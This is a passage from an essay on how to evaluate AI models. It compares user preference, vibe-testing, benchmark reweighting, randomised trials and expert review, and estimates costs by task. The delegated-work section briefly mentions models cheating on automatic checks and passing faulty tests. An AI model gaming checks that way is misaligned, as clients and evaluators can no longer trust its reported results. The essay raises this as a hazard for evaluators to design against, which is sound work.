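Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in these standards should help agree on them. An AI tutor would have to help students learn, even when they would rather have the answer. This seems right for roles such as tutor or doctor, where people already broadly agree on what good work is. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which may act as a tutor, a friend and a typist within the same hour. The companies and experts who turn each standard into a test may also favour their own idea of what users need.

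### Users as judges of their own aims

That danger is the best reason to ask users. LMArena co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos argued in the company's January 2026 funding announcement that measuring the real usefulness of AI requires putting it in the hands of real users. He was promoting a company that sells such measurements, but he has a point. A test writer can't know that one person needs a two-line email because her manager ignores long ones. His argument supports studying real users, though, and votes are only one way to do that. The medical trial did it by giving people chatbots and checking the decisions they made.

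People who choose models for themselves seem to want more than a pleasant answer. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, about "vibe-testing", or informally trying a model on one's own tasks. They found that 82% had done it, and 86% had used a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When asked how they judged the answers, 92% named correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well the answer fitted their work. An Arena voter can apply the same criteria, but these users are better placed to do so because they know the task and can often run the code or send the email.

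The researchers then tried to automate this kind of testing. They described four imagined users, from a beginner to an advanced programmer, and had language models compare answers to standard coding problems from each user's point of view. One comparison was between GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B:

| Version of the problem | GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner | For the advanced programmer |
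|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 91% |
| Reworded, but not for a particular user | 6% | 93% |
| Rewritten for that user | 77% | 58% |

Both users had the same original problems, so changing the point of view was enough to change which model won. Rewriting the problem for the beginner then reversed the result again. A single ranking would not show either reversal. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the users were imagined and two of the three judges were the competing models. A real beginner might also have disagreed with the language model's idea of what beginners like.

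In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) use preferences to correct benchmarks. Their method weights about 21,000 existing test questions so that models ranked higher by preference also get higher total scores. They tested the weights on large models that were not used to set them. The weighted scores put 78% of pairs of models in the same order as a ranking by helpfulness, compared with 54% when every question counted equally.

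The result is weaker evidence about what users prefer than it seems, because the "preferences" came from reward models. When the researchers used a different reward model for helpfulness, the agreement was only 62%, no better than using the single most predictive group of questions. If a reward model scores long or assertive answers higher, the corrected benchmark may rank the models that write them higher too.

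The method could be more useful if it used a ranking from randomised trials instead of a ranking by preference, and the mathematics allows this. Evaluators could then use cheap test questions to estimate how new models would do in trials. However, setting the weights normally takes about 1,000 models, far more than anyone could put through a trial. In the best case 20 were enough, but the researchers found those 20 using information that an evaluator wouldn't have in advance.

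Preference is the right measure when the person choosing is the one the result is for, can see all of it, and wants it for its own sake. A bedtime story meets these conditions fairly well. If a father and his daughter like one story better than another, no later test could show that they were wrong. Patients can't see the whole result of medical advice, and students usually don't want homework help for its own sake. When other people bear the consequences, as with refunds or price-fixing, the user's preference can't be the only measure.

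### Which measure for which task

The costs below are rough estimates for a basic comparison, mostly at the rates of pay and review costs in the studies described earlier.

| Task | Measure that fits best | Approximate cost | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | Choices by the intended readers | £520 to compare two models | Judging a sample instead of the whole work |
| Factual advice | Answer key for simple facts, randomised trial for decisions | £24,000 for a trial of ten models | Invented cases that differ from real ones |
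| Tutoring | Later exam without the model | About 525 students per tutor | Testing too soon or too narrowly |
| Delegated work | End-state check, plus expert review | From 61 cents for an automatic check to $86 for a review | Faulty tests, cheating and unchecked parts |

The estimate for creative writing assumes 260 choices, enough to detect a model that readers prefer 60% of the time, with ten minutes' reading per choice and pay of £12 an hour. The readers should be people who like that kind of writing, because a crime novel doesn't need to please people who don't read crime novels. Ten minutes is enough for a short story but not for a novel, which may start well and get much worse in later chapters. Some writing also has a purpose beyond pleasing its reader, such as an advertisement, for which sales are a better measure than readers' preferences.

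Checking whether factual advice is correct costs less than running a trial and is often good enough. Someone who asks when a museum opens will probably use a correct answer correctly, so a trial would add little. A trial is worth the money when people may leave out important details or misunderstand the reply, as they did in the medical trial.

The figure for tutoring is the number of students needed for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in exam scores when students are randomly assigned to tutors. Preference still matters, because students learn nothing from a tutor they refuse to use. A trial should therefore count the exam results of students who gave up on their tutor.

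Delegated work needs both automatic checks and expert review because each misses different faults. An automatic check can cover every job but detects only the faults its writer thought of. An expert can notice a misshapen 3D model behind an attractive picture, but reviewing a thousand jobs would cost $86,000. An evaluator could run the automatic check on every job and have experts inspect a random sample, including jobs that passed. Among the models whose work is sound, the client can then choose the one whose style she likes.
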